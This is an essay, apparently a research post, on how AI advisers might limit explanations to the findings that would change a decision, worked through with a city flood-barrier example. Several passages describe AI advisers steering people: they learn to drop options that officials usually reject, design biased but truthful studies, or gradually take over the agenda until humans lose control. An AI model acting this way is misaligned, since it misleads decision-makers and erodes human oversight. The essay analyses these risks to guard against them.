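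These effects do cancel in expectation, though. Helping the old lady might lead to a murderous dictator in the next century, but it is equally plausible that not helping her would. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and considers it harmless, because the effects give you no reason to prefer either option. An adviser can therefore leave them out, however many there are.

In complex cluelessness, there are reasons to think that one option has much better remote effects, reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out bednets to prevent malaria. The standard calculation of its benefits counts only the deaths it prevents among children under five. But saving children also changes the size of the population, which may have larger total effects, and there are reasonable arguments both that a larger population is good and that it is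 bad. An adviser can state this crux in one sentence, but that doesn't help the donor decide.

More research could make this worse for a while. A mayor with no evidence about how a barrier would affect her region over the next two centuries can treat the possibilities as balanced. She can no longer do that if an AI system gives her 500 findings that point one way and 500 of quite different kinds that point the other way.

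A sceptic would reply that a rational person assigns each outcome a single probability and picks the option with the best expected result. Greaves allows that this may be right, but explores another view, on which the evidence supports a set of probabilities. On the most permissive rule she considers, an option is acceptable unless some other option does better on every probability in the set. If the city's set runs from 0.2 to 0.8, both building and not building are acceptable, so the briefing can be short but won't settle whether to build.

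*Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* offers a more practical reply. It calls the author's estimates on such questions fragile, because even an hour's thought would probably change them, though much uncertainty would remain. It concludes that people should work harder on these questions instead of guessing at them while carefully studying easier, less important ones. This suits the proposal fairly well, since an adviser could tell the mayor which estimate is fragile and what it would take to improve it.

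Other philosophers are less hopeful. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that the problem is worse than Greaves believes. Andreas Mogensen, in *Maximal Cluelessness* (2019), concludes that no compelling decision theory fits a long-term view without understating how uncertain the future is. If they are right, some decisions have no useful explanation, short or long.

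### Cruxes in unfamiliar words

A crux can be a single sentence and still take an hour to understand. Suppose the case for the barrier depends on whether "the annual maxima are stationary". A hydrologist knows this means that the river's largest flood each year follows the same pattern as in the past, but the mayor may not. If the sentence contains two terms she doesn't know, each of their definitions uses two more, and each of those definitions uses another two, she needs 14 definitions before she can think about the barrier.

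Often a translation is enough, such as "Are big floods becoming more common?" for the mayor. But somebody has to check that the translation means the same as the original. Even OpenAI's Navier–Stokes code and paper reportedly didn't match.

The mayor also has to learn each term only once. After a few years of flood planning she will know what "stationary" means, and her briefings can be shorter. But they won't get shorter if the AI system introduces new concepts as quickly as it produces findings. Some of its concepts may be unfamiliar to the specialists as well, and then nobody can translate them for her.

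### A hundred decisions a day

Even if every explanation is short, there may be too many of them:

reading time = decisions × cruxes per decision × minutes per crux

With ten decisions a day, three cruxes each and five minutes for each crux, the mayor reads for two and a half hours. With 100 decisions, she would need 25 hours a day. If she can spare eight hours, she has less than five minutes for each decision, which isn't enough for even one crux. AI systems could easily increase the number of decisions, because analysis that takes little effort lets a city consider choices it used to leave alone, such as when to clear each drain.

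The city could batch decisions that have cruxes in common. If 100 flood-related decisions depend on the same 12 questions about the river, the mayor can read about all 12 in an hour. But the same answer can matter differently to each decision, as it did for the city and the campsite. And if she gets one of the 12 wrong, she may get dozens of decisions wrong.

Delegating the decisions divides the reading among more people but doesn't reduce the total. Ten officials with ten decisions each would spend two and a half hours a day reading, plus whatever time they need to coordinate. Coordinating could take a long time if a drain in one official's district empties into another's.

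Standing rules save more time. The mayor could decide once that the city will clear any drain with more than a 10% chance of blocking, and ask to see only the unusual cases. If five decisions in 100 reach her, she reads for 75 minutes. She then needs to understand the rule and how often it goes wrong, rather than every decision. The risk is that the rule won't send her unusual cases that look ordinary. She could check for these by asking to see a few randomly chosen routine decisions each month.

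Choosing what to explain is also harder when a finding bears on many decisions. If the decisions are separate, the finding's total value is the sum of its values to each. A finding about rainfall might be worth nothing to the mayor's barrier decision but $100 to each of 10,000 households deciding whether to buy sandbags, or $1 million in total. An AI system that explained only what mattered to the mayor's decision would leave it out.

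Such simple addition doesn't work when decisions are linked. If the city can afford only one of two barriers, a finding about the northern river may determine whether it should build the southern one. Decisions can also affect what the city learns later, as when it lays foundations and then watches the river before finishing the barrier. To calculate the value of a finding exactly, an analyst has to work backwards from the last decision through every possible sequence of choices and results. Ten yearly decisions, each with two options and two possible findings, make about a million sequences, and thirty make about a billion billion.

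Analysts can shorten the calculation by treating the decisions as separate, or by looking only one step ahead. Either shortcut can miss findings that are valuable only in combination.

### Conditions for a short explanation

An explanation is most likely to stay short for a recurring decision with fixed options and familiar concepts, such as when to clear a drain. The city can use a rule, check samples of the evidence behind it, and learn from the results. A decision about a one-off barrier can also have a short explanation if a few findings account for most of the value, or if the system can add up many small ones and somebody competent can spot-check them. An explanation is least likely to stay short for a choice whose effects last for centuries and where each new study may change the question.

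No study published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have directly measured how the number of cruxes changes as findings multiply for a single decision. The closest evidence is Reber and colleagues' comparison of rollouts, in which the number of distinct cruxes levelled off in one test but not in the other. But rollouts are repeated attempts at the same question, so adding more of them may not affect the number of cruxes the way new findings would.

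In a direct test, researchers would give an AI system 10, 100 and then 1,000 findings about a simulated river. At each stage, they would look for the shortest briefing that let officials decide nearly as well as an ideal reasoner who had read everything. They would have to measure how long officials took to both read and check the briefing, because if they counted only reading time, a tally of the findings would always score best.

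## Who chooses the decisions that explanations serve

Whoever brought the barrier to the mayor's attention also chose which plans to compare and whose losses to count. Those choices largely determined which findings could be cruxes before any AI system looked for them. Lenders make a similar choice when they pick one of several true counterfactuals, as do analysts when they decide which facts their model treats as uncertain. Political scientists call this agenda power and have studied it since the 1960s.

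### Issues that never come up

Sociologists studying who ran American cities kept finding that a few people held most of the power, while political scientists found that many people shared it. In *Two Faces of Power*, Bachrach and Baratz (1962) blamed the assumptions and methods of both groups for the disagreement. The political scientists recorded who got their way in actual decisions, a method that misses anyone who uses power to keep an issue from reaching a decision. In *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), Bachrach and Baratz called this use of power nondecision-making, which means limiting decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures.

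Suppose developers want to keep building houses on low ground outside the area the barrier would protect, and the council never schedules a vote on whether to stop them. An AI system finds that these houses will flood every few years. The finding doesn't affect the decision about the barrier, so a focused explanation for the mayor leaves it out. An auditor could check every briefing she receives and find nothing wrong.

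This can happen even if nobody intends it. Bachrach and Baratz describe a president who sends Congress only the bills he expects it to pass. All his proposals become law, but that doesn't show he has power over Congress. Similarly, if developers reward an AI system for advice that officials accept, it might stop raising plans that officials usually reject, and its acceptance rate would be high as a result.

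### Winning by the order of votes

Even when an issue does come to a vote, the order of the proposals can decide the outcome. *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (McKelvey, 1976) shows how someone who controls that order can lead a majority, one vote at a time, to almost any result.

Suppose the city has already adopted the phased plan, but the council's chair wants the full barrier. The three voting members rank four plans as follows:

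| Member | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Phased plan | Full barrier | Flood walls | Pumps |
| B | Flood walls | Pumps | Phased plan | Full barrier |
| C | Pumps | Phased plan | Full barrier | Flood walls |

The chair first proposes replacing the phased plan with pumps, and B and C vote for it. She then proposes replacing pumps with flood walls, and A and B vote for it. Finally, she proposes replacing flood walls with the full barrier, and A and C vote for it. The council ends up with the full barrier, although all three members prefer the phased plan they started with. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) confirmed that under fairly weak assumptions an agenda can lead to outcomes like this, which everyone likes less than some alternative.

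An adviser could have given the members an accurate, focused explanation before each vote. None of the three explanations would have mentioned that everyone prefers the phased plan to the full barrier, because no vote compared those two.

Members who look ahead can resist this if the chair has to announce all her proposals in advance. The best she can then get is flood walls. But Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022) show in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* that foresight doesn't protect members if the chair can choose each proposal after seeing the previous vote. With three rounds, the chair again gets the full barrier, and A and C vote for her proposal every time. In the first round, A votes for pumps, her least favorite option, because she expects that switching to pumps will lead to the full barrier, while keeping the phased plan would eventually lead to flood walls. She prefers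 the barrier to flood walls.

The chair can do this because, for every plan except her favourite, there is another that both she and a majority prefer. Ali and colleagues show that this is usually true when a choice has three or more dimensions, so a chair can gain by bundling the barrier with unrelated matters. Members are much better protected if they can always reopen the question, so the chair also needs a deadline and has a reason to invent one if none exists.

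Real chairs have less control than this suggests. *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) points out that McKelvey assumes a chair who knows everyone's preferences and voters who will support a change they barely prefer. Moving a group far from the centre of its members' opinions usually takes an impractical number of votes or wild swings between proposals. British and American parliamentary procedure also normally puts the existing policy to the vote last. Under that rule, the chair could win only with a plan that beats the phased plan directly, and only pumps would do so.

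### Take it or leave it

A department that can put just one proposal to voters has a simpler kind of power. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied officials who want to spend as much as possible and need a majority to approve their budget. Voters can't amend the proposal. If they reject it, they get the fallback budget set by law.

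Suppose the middle voter wants to spend $40 million on flood defences and dislikes overspending and underspending equally. If the fallback is nothing, the department can ask for $80 million and win, because that is no worse for her than having no defences. If the fallback is $30 million, she will accept at most $50 million. The worse the fallback, the more the department can get, so Romer and Rosenthal warn that making agencies justify their budgets from zero could lead to larger budgets.

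Oregon's school districts later provided a test. Before 1987, if voters rejected a district's proposed budget, its spending from this source often fell back to a very low level or zero. From 1987 to 1990, the fallback was at least the previous year's spending in dollars. In *The twilight of the setter?*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found that this change sharply limited the districts' ability to threaten voters with the fallback.

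An adviser can create a bad fallback by leaving out an option. If an adviser compared the $40 million barrier only with having no barrier, they could truthfully report that the embankment finding, which put the probability of flooding at 0.45, justified building the barrier. But the phased plan would have an expected cost of only about $26 million if the city finished it in time. The embankment is a crux for the choice the adviser offered, but it does not affect the choice between the phased plan and the full barrier, because the phased plan is better both before and after the finding.

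### Steering with honest reports

Someone who can't control the city's options can still control what it finds out. Kamenica (2019) defines persuasion as influencing behaviour by providing information, rather than by changing incentives or making something easier to do. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked how much an honest persuader can influence a perfectly rational listener. Their persuader chooses an investigation and must report the result truthfully, whatever it is. The listener knows how the investigation works and why the persuader chose it.

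Suppose an adviser wants the city to build the barrier, whether or not there will be a flood. The city would not build at the original probability of 0.3, which means a severe flood in 30 out of 100 equally likely futures. The adviser designs a study that raises an alarm in all 30 of those futures and in 45 of the other 70. If the alarm goes off, the probability of a flood is 30 in 75, or 0.4. At that probability the city is indifferent between building and not building, and we can assume that it builds.

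| Study | Chance that the city builds | City's expected cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 30 |
| One that reveals whether the flood will come | 30% | 12 |
| The adviser's | 75% | 30 |

The city builds in 75% of possible futures, although a flood comes in only 30% of them. The city is no better off than if it had never seen the study. In the original example, a prosecutor gets a judge to convict 60% of defendants, even though the judge knows that 70% are innocent.

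An alarm from this study is true, and it is a crux, because the city would not have built after an all-clear. So reporting only what would change the choice does not protect the city from this adviser. Value of information is a better test here, because the study's value is correctly calculated as zero. But the adviser can defeat this test too by making the study slightly more accurate. If an alarm meant a probability of 0.41, the city would still build about 73% of the time, and the study would be worth about $0.7 million. A system that reported anything with a positive value would report it.

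The city's best defence is to pay for another study that this adviser didn't design. Once the alarm has gone off, knowing whether the flood will come would be worth $24 million, up from $18 million at the start, because the city is now as unsure as it can be about whether to build.

A real adviser could rarely tune a study so exactly. But an adviser who knows roughly how different tests behave can favour ones that seldom miss a flood and often give false alarms. Such tests may also be preferable for good reasons, so it is hard to tell a biased adviser from a cautious one.

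### Whose losses count

An adviser who favours no option still has to choose whose payoffs to use. Suppose the AI system has a finding about snow that by itself would lower the probability of flooding to 0.1, in addition to the earlier findings about rainfall (0.35) and the embankment (0.45).

| Decision-maker | Choice | Decision threshold | Findings that would change the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
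| Resident | Whether to pay $1,500 for storage to protect $10,000 of belongings | 0.15 | Snow |
| Insurer | Whether to sell cover at $33 for every $100 insured | 0.33 | Rainfall, embankment |
| City | Whether to build the barrier | 0.4 | Embankment |
| Ministry | Whether to spend $25 million on emergency measures that would prevent $50 million of damage | 0.5 | None |

A briefing written for the insurer would leave out the only finding that should change what the resident does. A briefing for the ministry could reasonably contain no findings. All four might use the same AI system, and if the insurer is paying for it, the resident may see only the insurer's briefing.

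The same problem arises inside the city. Its figure of $100 million for a severe flood depends on which losses it counts. If it counts only damage to public buildings and businesses, the loss might be $70 million, and the threshold would rise to 0.57. The embankment finding would then leave the city's choice unchanged. If it also counts damage to towns downstream, the loss might be $160 million and the threshold 0.25, and the city should have decided to build before it heard about the embankment. The finding changes the choice only if the estimated loss falls somewhere between these two figures.

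### Standards that courts have set

In some fields, the law determines what an adviser or company must tell people. In TSC Industries v. Northway (1976), the US Supreme Court considered what a company had to tell its shareholders before they voted on selling its assets. The Court held that an omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. The shareholder doesn't have to show that the fact would have changed the vote.

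That standard covers more than cruxes, because a fact can matter to a reasonable person without changing their vote. But the Court rejected a looser test, which covered anything a shareholder might consider important, because it worried that companies afraid of lawsuits would "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information".

Medicine has a similar rule. In Canterbury v. Spence (1972), a federal appeals court in Washington heard the case of a young man who became paralysed after a back operation. His surgeon had not told him that the operation carried about a 1% risk of paralysis. The court held that a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would likely consider it significant when deciding about the treatment. It rejected doctors' customs as the standard for what patients should be told.

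The UK Supreme Court took this further in Montgomery v. Lanarkshire Health Board (2015). Nadine Montgomery was a small woman with diabetes, and there was a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician did not tell her this, partly because she thought the risk of serious harm was small and that knowing about it would lead women to ask for a caesarean. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was left with severe disabilities.

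The court held that doctors must disclose any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider significant, and any that the doctor should realise matters to this particular patient. They must also discuss reasonable alternative treatments. In the city's case, that duty would have stopped the adviser from leaving out the phased plan.

Both medical rulings separate the duty to disclose from the right to compensation. A patient who wants damages has to show that the missing information would have led to a different choice. The doctor's duty does not depend on this, so doctors can't excuse their silence by guessing that the patient would have gone ahead anyway.

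In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider doubt that such duties help people much. They argue that lawmakers keep adding disclosures because they look cheap, though most people don't read or use them. A single disclosure can be too long to absorb, and even short ones can be too numerous, which is the problem for the mayor with a hundred decisions a day. Ben-Shahar and Schneider think people often want advice instead of information. That may be true, but someone who takes advice depends even more on the adviser's choice of options and payoffs.

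### AI systems as advisers

An AI system can accept the question a user asks or suggest that the user should be asking a different one. *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, compares what ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did in four invented situations with what Forethought believed they should have done.

In one scenario, the head of an AI company has a safety team that can't rule out that a new model is deceptive. The team wants a pause, but two competitors are rumoured to be close behind. The AI systems mostly responded with long analyses of the strategic situation and advice on what to do. Forethought wanted them to point out that he had more options than simply pausing or continuing. For example, the company could publish its findings, ask its competitors whether the rumours were true, or pause for 90 days with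 set conditions for resuming. Forethought also wanted them to ask what evidence would make him pause, and whether he should be deciding alone.

In another situation, an executive had to divide computing power among four teams and attached their plans. The systems immediately discussed the details of the plans and seldom addressed whether one meeting was a good way to make such an important decision. The attached document seems to have determined what they discussed.

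In the situation most relevant to focused explanations, a senator's aide asks which two or three of about a dozen health bills to prioritise. The senator wants bills that can pass and will be popular in her state. One bill would prepare the country for pandemics, but it does badly on both criteria. Its benefits would not change the choice by the senator's own standards, so a strictly focused explanation would omit them. Forethought wants the system to mention the bill separately, say openly that it probably doesn't meet the senator's criteria, and then return to the question. A couple of the systems mentioned the bill's benefits, but only in passing.

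Forethought spent a couple of days on this work and calls its conclusions very tentative. It wrote both the situations and the ideal answers, and it didn't count how often each system challenged a question. A user in a hurry might well prefer the answers it criticised. Its draft guidance allows for this: the system should hold back if the user would find a challenge frustrating, and challenge more strongly as the stakes rise.

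A system that suggests better options also gains agenda power. If the head of the AI company hears about the 90-day pause only because his AI system suggested it, the system has influenced what he considers. If many people ask the same system, they may all consider the same things. In *ChatGPT decreases idea diversity in brainstorming*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025) reanalysed experiments in which people thought up ideas with or without ChatGPT. In one task, people invented a toy that used a brick and a fan. Most of the ideas from people with ChatGPT overlapped, and nine of them, working separately, gave their toys the same name. Planning flood defences is different from inventing toys, but if fifty cities ask one model for options, they could all miss the same plan.

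Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how such influence could grow in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that governments, economies and cultures serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and take part. As AI systems take over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want, and people have fewer ways to make them respond. This can happen without any AI system seizing power. In the city, an AI system might first summarise the findings, then suggest the options, and eventually draw up the list of decisions for the mayor to make. Each step would save her time, and she might never notice when she gave up control. The argument is about what could happen and doesn't measure how far any city has gone.

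### Possible remedies

An adviser can partly resolve the dispute over whose losses count fairly easily, by reporting the flood loss at which the decision changes instead of choosing one figure for the loss. With the flood probability at 0.45, the barrier beats having no defences for anyone who puts the loss above about $89 million. The insurer, the downstream towns and the mayor can all use that threshold, even if they never agree on the loss. This is harder when the payoffs differ in several ways, such as money, lives and damage to wildlife. An adviser could then calculate the cruxes under three or four payoff functions, but somebody would have to choose the functions, and the mayor would have more to read.

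Rival advisers could help counter the biased study. Suppose a second adviser opposes the barrier and can commission any study. After an alarm that leaves the probability at 0.4, even a little more evidence could tip the city against building, so this adviser would look for some. The first adviser would then have a reason to add more. In the model, this contest ends only when they have revealed whether the flood will come. In practice, it would stop when the studies became too expensive or nobody could learn any more. Rivalry works only if the advisers want different things. Two copies of the same AI system might design the same study, and both might overlook the phased plan.

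A published list of the decisions the AI system is working on, with the options it has compared for each, would let outsiders spot what is missing. A resident might notice that the list included the barrier but not the houses on low ground. Few residents would read a list of ten thousand drain clearances, but journalists and local groups might search it. The encyclopedia entry *Nondecision Making* suggests that challenging this kind of exclusion takes wider participation, and that the new participants need enough knowledge to take part. The list would supply some of that knowledge, but it wouldn't give anyone a say in what it includes.

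If a few hundred residents had the right to add a plan to the city's comparison, the adviser could no longer leave out the phased plan. Romer and Rosenthal trace the department's power to its monopoly over proposals, and this right would end that monopoly. It would not have helped the council in its sequence of three votes, because the phased plan was already among the options. The council members needed the right to hold a final vote between the winner and the phased plan, which they had started with. The phased plan would have won that vote three to none.

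Opening up the agenda has drawbacks. Romer and Rosenthal note that a controlled agenda always produces a decision, while free competition between proposals may never settle on one. The council could keep voting forever, because pumps beat the phased plan, flood walls beat pumps, the full barrier beats flood walls, and the phased plan beats the full barrier. AI systems also make it easy to write a thousand proposals, so the city would need a minimum number of signatures and a closing date. A closing date would give some power back to whoever sets it, and residents who heard about the decision too late could not use the right.

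## What people can no longer ask when they are told only what matters

A right to add plans helps only residents who can think of a plan to add. Suppose the adviser is honest and nobody has left anything out on purpose. A resident reads in a focused explanation of the city's decision that a weak embankment has raised the probability of a severe flood to 0.45, and that the barrier is worth building if that probability is above 0.4. She can see that the city chose correctly between building the barrier and not building it.

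Suppose also that $90 million of the $100 million loss would occur in one low-lying warehouse district, where the goods are worth far more than the buildings. The city could move the warehouses to higher ground for $15 million, and a severe flood would then cost only $10 million.

| Plan | Expected cost if the probability is 0.3 ($ million) | If it is 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 30 | 45 |
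| Build the barrier | 40 | 40 |
| Phased plan, if finished in time | 20.5 | 25.8 |
| Move the warehouses | 18 | 19.5 |

Moving the warehouses is the cheapest plan at both probabilities. But the location of the damage doesn't affect the choice between the barrier and no barrier, because a $100 million loss is the same size anywhere. A focused explanation therefore omits the warehouses, although learning about them is what would most likely make the resident think of moving them.

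### What understanding lets a person do

Modern philosophers mostly studied knowledge and neglected understanding until the end of the twentieth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Several who returned to it define understanding partly by what it lets a person do. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), James Woodward argued that a good explanation lets people answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Alison Hills holds that someone who understands why a claim is true can explain it and work out similar cases for herself. Grimm (2014) holds in *Understanding as knowledge of causes* that people primarily understand how one thing in the world depends on another, rather than a statement about that dependence.

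The resident knows on good authority that the threshold is 0.4. Unless she grasps what makes it 0.4, she can't do much with the number:

| Question | Answer | What she needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Would the barrier still be worth building if the probability fell to 0.38? | No | The threshold |
| Would it be worth building at $48 million? | No | That the threshold is the barrier's cost divided by the flood loss |
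| Should a town with the same risk, $60 million to lose and a $20 million barrier build it? | Yes | The same |
| Is there a better plan than the barrier? | Yes | Where the damage would fall |

Her explanation covers only the top row. One more sentence, about how the threshold depends on cost and loss, would let her answer the next two questions and any others like them. It would be well worth adding to the briefing, but it still wouldn't lead her to the warehouses.

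An AI system could answer all four questions if she asked. She might well ask about the price, because she knows the barrier has one, but she has no particular reason to ask about warehouses.

### Pricing what nobody has listed

The formula for the value of information covers only the options and possible facts that someone has already listed. If the only options are the barrier and no barrier, learning where the damage would fall is worth nothing. Adding the option of moving the warehouses cuts the city's expected cost, at the original probability of 0.3, from $30 million to $18 million. That $12 million saving is more than the $8.3 million the city would gain from learning all three of its uncertain inputs exactly, but nobody can calculate it until someone has thought of moving the warehouses.

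Economists who study unawareness have worked mostly on missing facts rather than missing options. Quiggin (2013), in *The value of information and the value of awareness*, defines the value of awareness as the gain in expected payoff when a decision-maker takes every possible state of the world into account, instead of only some. Suppose a farmer has never considered that a year might be dry, although half of them are. She plants for wet years, earns $100,000 in those and nothing in the others, and so averages $50,000. What she gains from realising that dry years occur depends on what else she can plant:

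| What she can plant | Best average income if she knows dry years occur | Value of awareness | Value of then knowing each year's weather in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each field suits either wet or dry years | $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 |
| A hardy crop does well in both | $90,000 | $40,000 | $10,000 |

The two values add up to $50,000 in both rows, and Quiggin proves that in his model the total stays the same for any set of choices with the same best incomes. Awareness is worth most when preparing for a new possibility is cheap, and a forecast is worth most when preparing for one possibility means giving up on another. An adviser who finds that no further survey is worth buying should therefore worry, because in Quiggin's model that is when an overlooked possibility could matter most.

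Somebody who does learn of a new possibility has to fit it in with her other beliefs. In 2013 Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule called reverse Bayesianism, which *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) writes as

*π*₁(*E*) / *π*₁(*F*) = *π*₀(*E*) / *π*₀(*F*)

where *π*₀ and *π*₁ are her probabilities before and after, and *E* and *F* are any two events she already knew about. Their ratio stays the same. Suppose the city's engineers give a severe flood 0.3 and no severe flood 0.7, then realise that a landslide could dam the river and burst. If they give the landslide 0.1, the other two shrink to 0.27 and 0.63. The rule gives them no help in choosing the 0.1.

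The rule also assumes that the discovery tells the engineers nothing about the possibilities they already had in mind. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) notes the possible objection that whoever mentions a new possibility may have a motive. If the landslide theory comes from the company that wants to build the barrier, the engineers may want to rethink the ordinary flood too. Unawareness even undermines the principle that free information can't hurt an ideal reasoner. In *The value of information under unawareness*, Galanis (2015) shows that free information can have negative value for someone who is unaware of some events, even if her probabilities for all the others are correct.

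People can expect surprises without being able to list them, and *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) models such beliefs. A city could estimate the chance of a surprise from its own record. Suppose that in four of its last twenty large projects, somebody came up with a much better plan within a year of the decision. The city might then estimate a 20% chance of this happening with the barrier, without knowing what the better plan would be.

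That estimate is enough to work out roughly how much keeping options open is worth. David Kreps gave the standard theory of this in a 1979 paper on "preference for flexibility". He considered people who choose a set of options now and pick one from it later, such as a diner who books a restaurant before she knows what she will feel like eating. She may prefer a longer menu even though she will order only one dish. Kreps proved that if she never prefers a menu with dishes removed, and meets one further condition, she chooses as if she had a list of possible future tastes and valued each menu by its best dish under each taste.

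Unlike Kreps's diner, who can read the menu, the city can't see a plan that nobody has invented, but it can do a similar calculation. Suppose it can pay $1 million to hold the barrier's price for a year, and a better plan would typically save $20 million. Waiting then brings an average gain of $4 million. If the 0.45 probability of a flood is spread evenly over thirty years, the risk during that year is about 2%, which adds an average cost of $2 million. Waiting therefore saves $1 million on average, provided that somebody in the city knows enough to think of the better plan.

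### Results that no decision needs

Many findings don't affect any upcoming decision. A strict version of the proposal would leave them unexplained, including most of the 722 manuscripts.

Number theory shows what people could lose this way. In the eighteenth century Leonhard Euler proved a theorem about the remainders left when powers of a number are divided. In 1940 the mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote that nobody had yet found a warlike use for number theory. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman used Euler's theorem in a cipher that later protected much internet traffic. For the two centuries before that, an adviser who explained only what pending decisions required would have had no reason to explain the theorem.

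The obvious answer is to store such results and have a machine look them up when a decision needs them. This would work for a decision already phrased in terms of remainders. But the three inventors weren't choosing between ciphers on a list. They were looking for a new kind of cipher, and it helped that they knew some number theory. (It's a single success, of course, and most old theorems have never protected anything.)

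### Lost skills and lost questions

People who rely on machines might lose the ability to do a task, or they might stop thinking of certain questions. Most of the evidence is about lost ability. An endoscopist who misses more growths than she used to has lost some skill, but she still asks whether there is one. If she stopped thinking to ask about anything her software doesn't mark, her results on the usual tests might not change.

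*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced software for spotting growths in the bowel. It compared examinations done without the software in the three months before and the three months after it was introduced. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these examinations before and 22.4% after (a drop of 6.0 points, 95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

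The centres also did almost twice as many examinations in the second period, partly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and they took more patients from the waiting list. Even with the software, endoscopists found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, which was no better than before the centres had it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the software's benefit by comparing it with doctors whose skills had already declined. But different patients or busier clinics could also explain some of the fall.

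A Japanese-led study by Okumura and colleagues found no decline. According to *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the study, it followed more than 4,700 matched examinations over three years, and endoscopists who were already good at finding growths got better even without the software. The study covered only one centre, and its authors included developers of the software. Together, the two results leave it uncertain whether such software makes doctors worse.

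The evidence from schools is stronger, because it includes a randomised trial. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested two versions of GPT-4 as a mathematics tutor, one that worked like ordinary ChatGPT and one with instructions meant to protect learning. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that the trial took place at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023, with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms. According to the abstract of the working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, students did 48% better in practice with the ordinary version and 127% better with the protective one, but when they later worked without AI, those who had used the ordinary version did 17% worse than students who had never had it. The protective version largely avoided this harm.

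Students who had used AI also overestimated how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton. The resident may likewise feel that she understands the barrier and so see no need to ask about it.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a later set of experiments on whether people keep trying. In one of them, 61% of the participants with an AI assistant said they used it mainly to get answers, and 27% said they used it for hints or clarifications. Those who asked for answers were less likely to persist with tasks than those who asked for help understanding or had no AI. In a test beforehand, the groups solved and skipped problems at similar rates, which suggests they started with similar skill and motivation. But people chose how to use the assistant, so the groups may have differed in some way the test didn't detect.

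Some of the evidence is encouraging. *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on students' learning motivation* lists several meta-analyses that found broadly positive effects of generative AI on grades, creativity and willingness to think hard. The Turkish trial shows why it matters whether students still had the AI when researchers tested them.

None of these studies measured which questions people ask. The closest large study covers the topics scientists choose. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. They used one language model to identify the 310,957 that used AI, and another to turn each paper's title and abstract into a point in a space where papers on similar topics lie close together. They then measured how far the most distant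 paper in a batch lay from the batch's centre. The median distance was 4.63% smaller for papers that used AI than for those that didn't.

They also found that papers citing the same earlier work cited one another 22% less often if the earlier work had used AI, which suggests that many people were working on one popular topic without much contact. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. The researchers found that scientists used AI more in areas with plenty of data, which may draw them away from questions with little data.

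Hao and colleagues call this a contraction of science, but they compared papers that used AI with papers that didn't. Papers that share any method, such as a type of microscope, might well cover less ground than papers that share none. AI papers were only 0.75% of the total, so science as a whole could have kept its full range. Most of them used older machine learning, not systems that write explanations. The researchers also say they can't fully establish cause and effect.

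In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett describe how scientists could narrow their questions without noticing. Under what they call an illusion of exploratory breadth, scientists believe they are considering every testable hypothesis but consider only those they can test with AI. Something similar happened when online studies became popular in social science. Researchers came to rely more on asking people about their behaviour and less on observing it, because questionnaires are easier to put online.

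Messeri and Crockett's paper is an essay, not an experiment, but they cite experiments on a related illusion. People who heard that scientists understood a phenomenon rated their own understanding of it higher, although they had learned nothing about it. Messeri and Crockett add that people prefer simple, quantitative explanations, which can make them feel they understand more than they do. "0.45 is above 0.4" is both simple and quantitative, so it may have this effect.

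Researchers could test this directly without much difficulty. They could give half of a group the resident's focused explanation and the other half a full report that mentions the warehouses on page 30, then ask everyone to suggest plans. If hardly anyone in either half suggested moving the warehouses, the focused explanation would have done little to limit what people suggested.

### Who else could ask

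Nobody understands everything they depend on, and this is usually fine. The mayor doesn't know how to test an embankment, but an engineer does and can raise questions the mayor wouldn't think of. On this view, telling the resident only what bears on her decision does no harm, because other people know the rest.

That is a good reply as long as the other people exist. At a week per manuscript, fifty mathematicians could read all 722 in about fifteen weeks. If that many manuscripts came out every week, reading them would take 722 mathematicians working full time. If the engineer also has more findings than she can read, and so gets only focused explanations, there may be nobody left who knows that the warehouses stand on low ground. Having a few people study each area thoroughly would help, but somebody would have to pay them to study things that no current decision requires.

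AI systems might raise the new questions instead. A system that has read every finding about the river could identify where the damage would fall and suggest moving the warehouses. The city could check that suggestion in a few days by getting a price for the move. For options this easy to check, an AI system's help could more than make up for what people no longer know.

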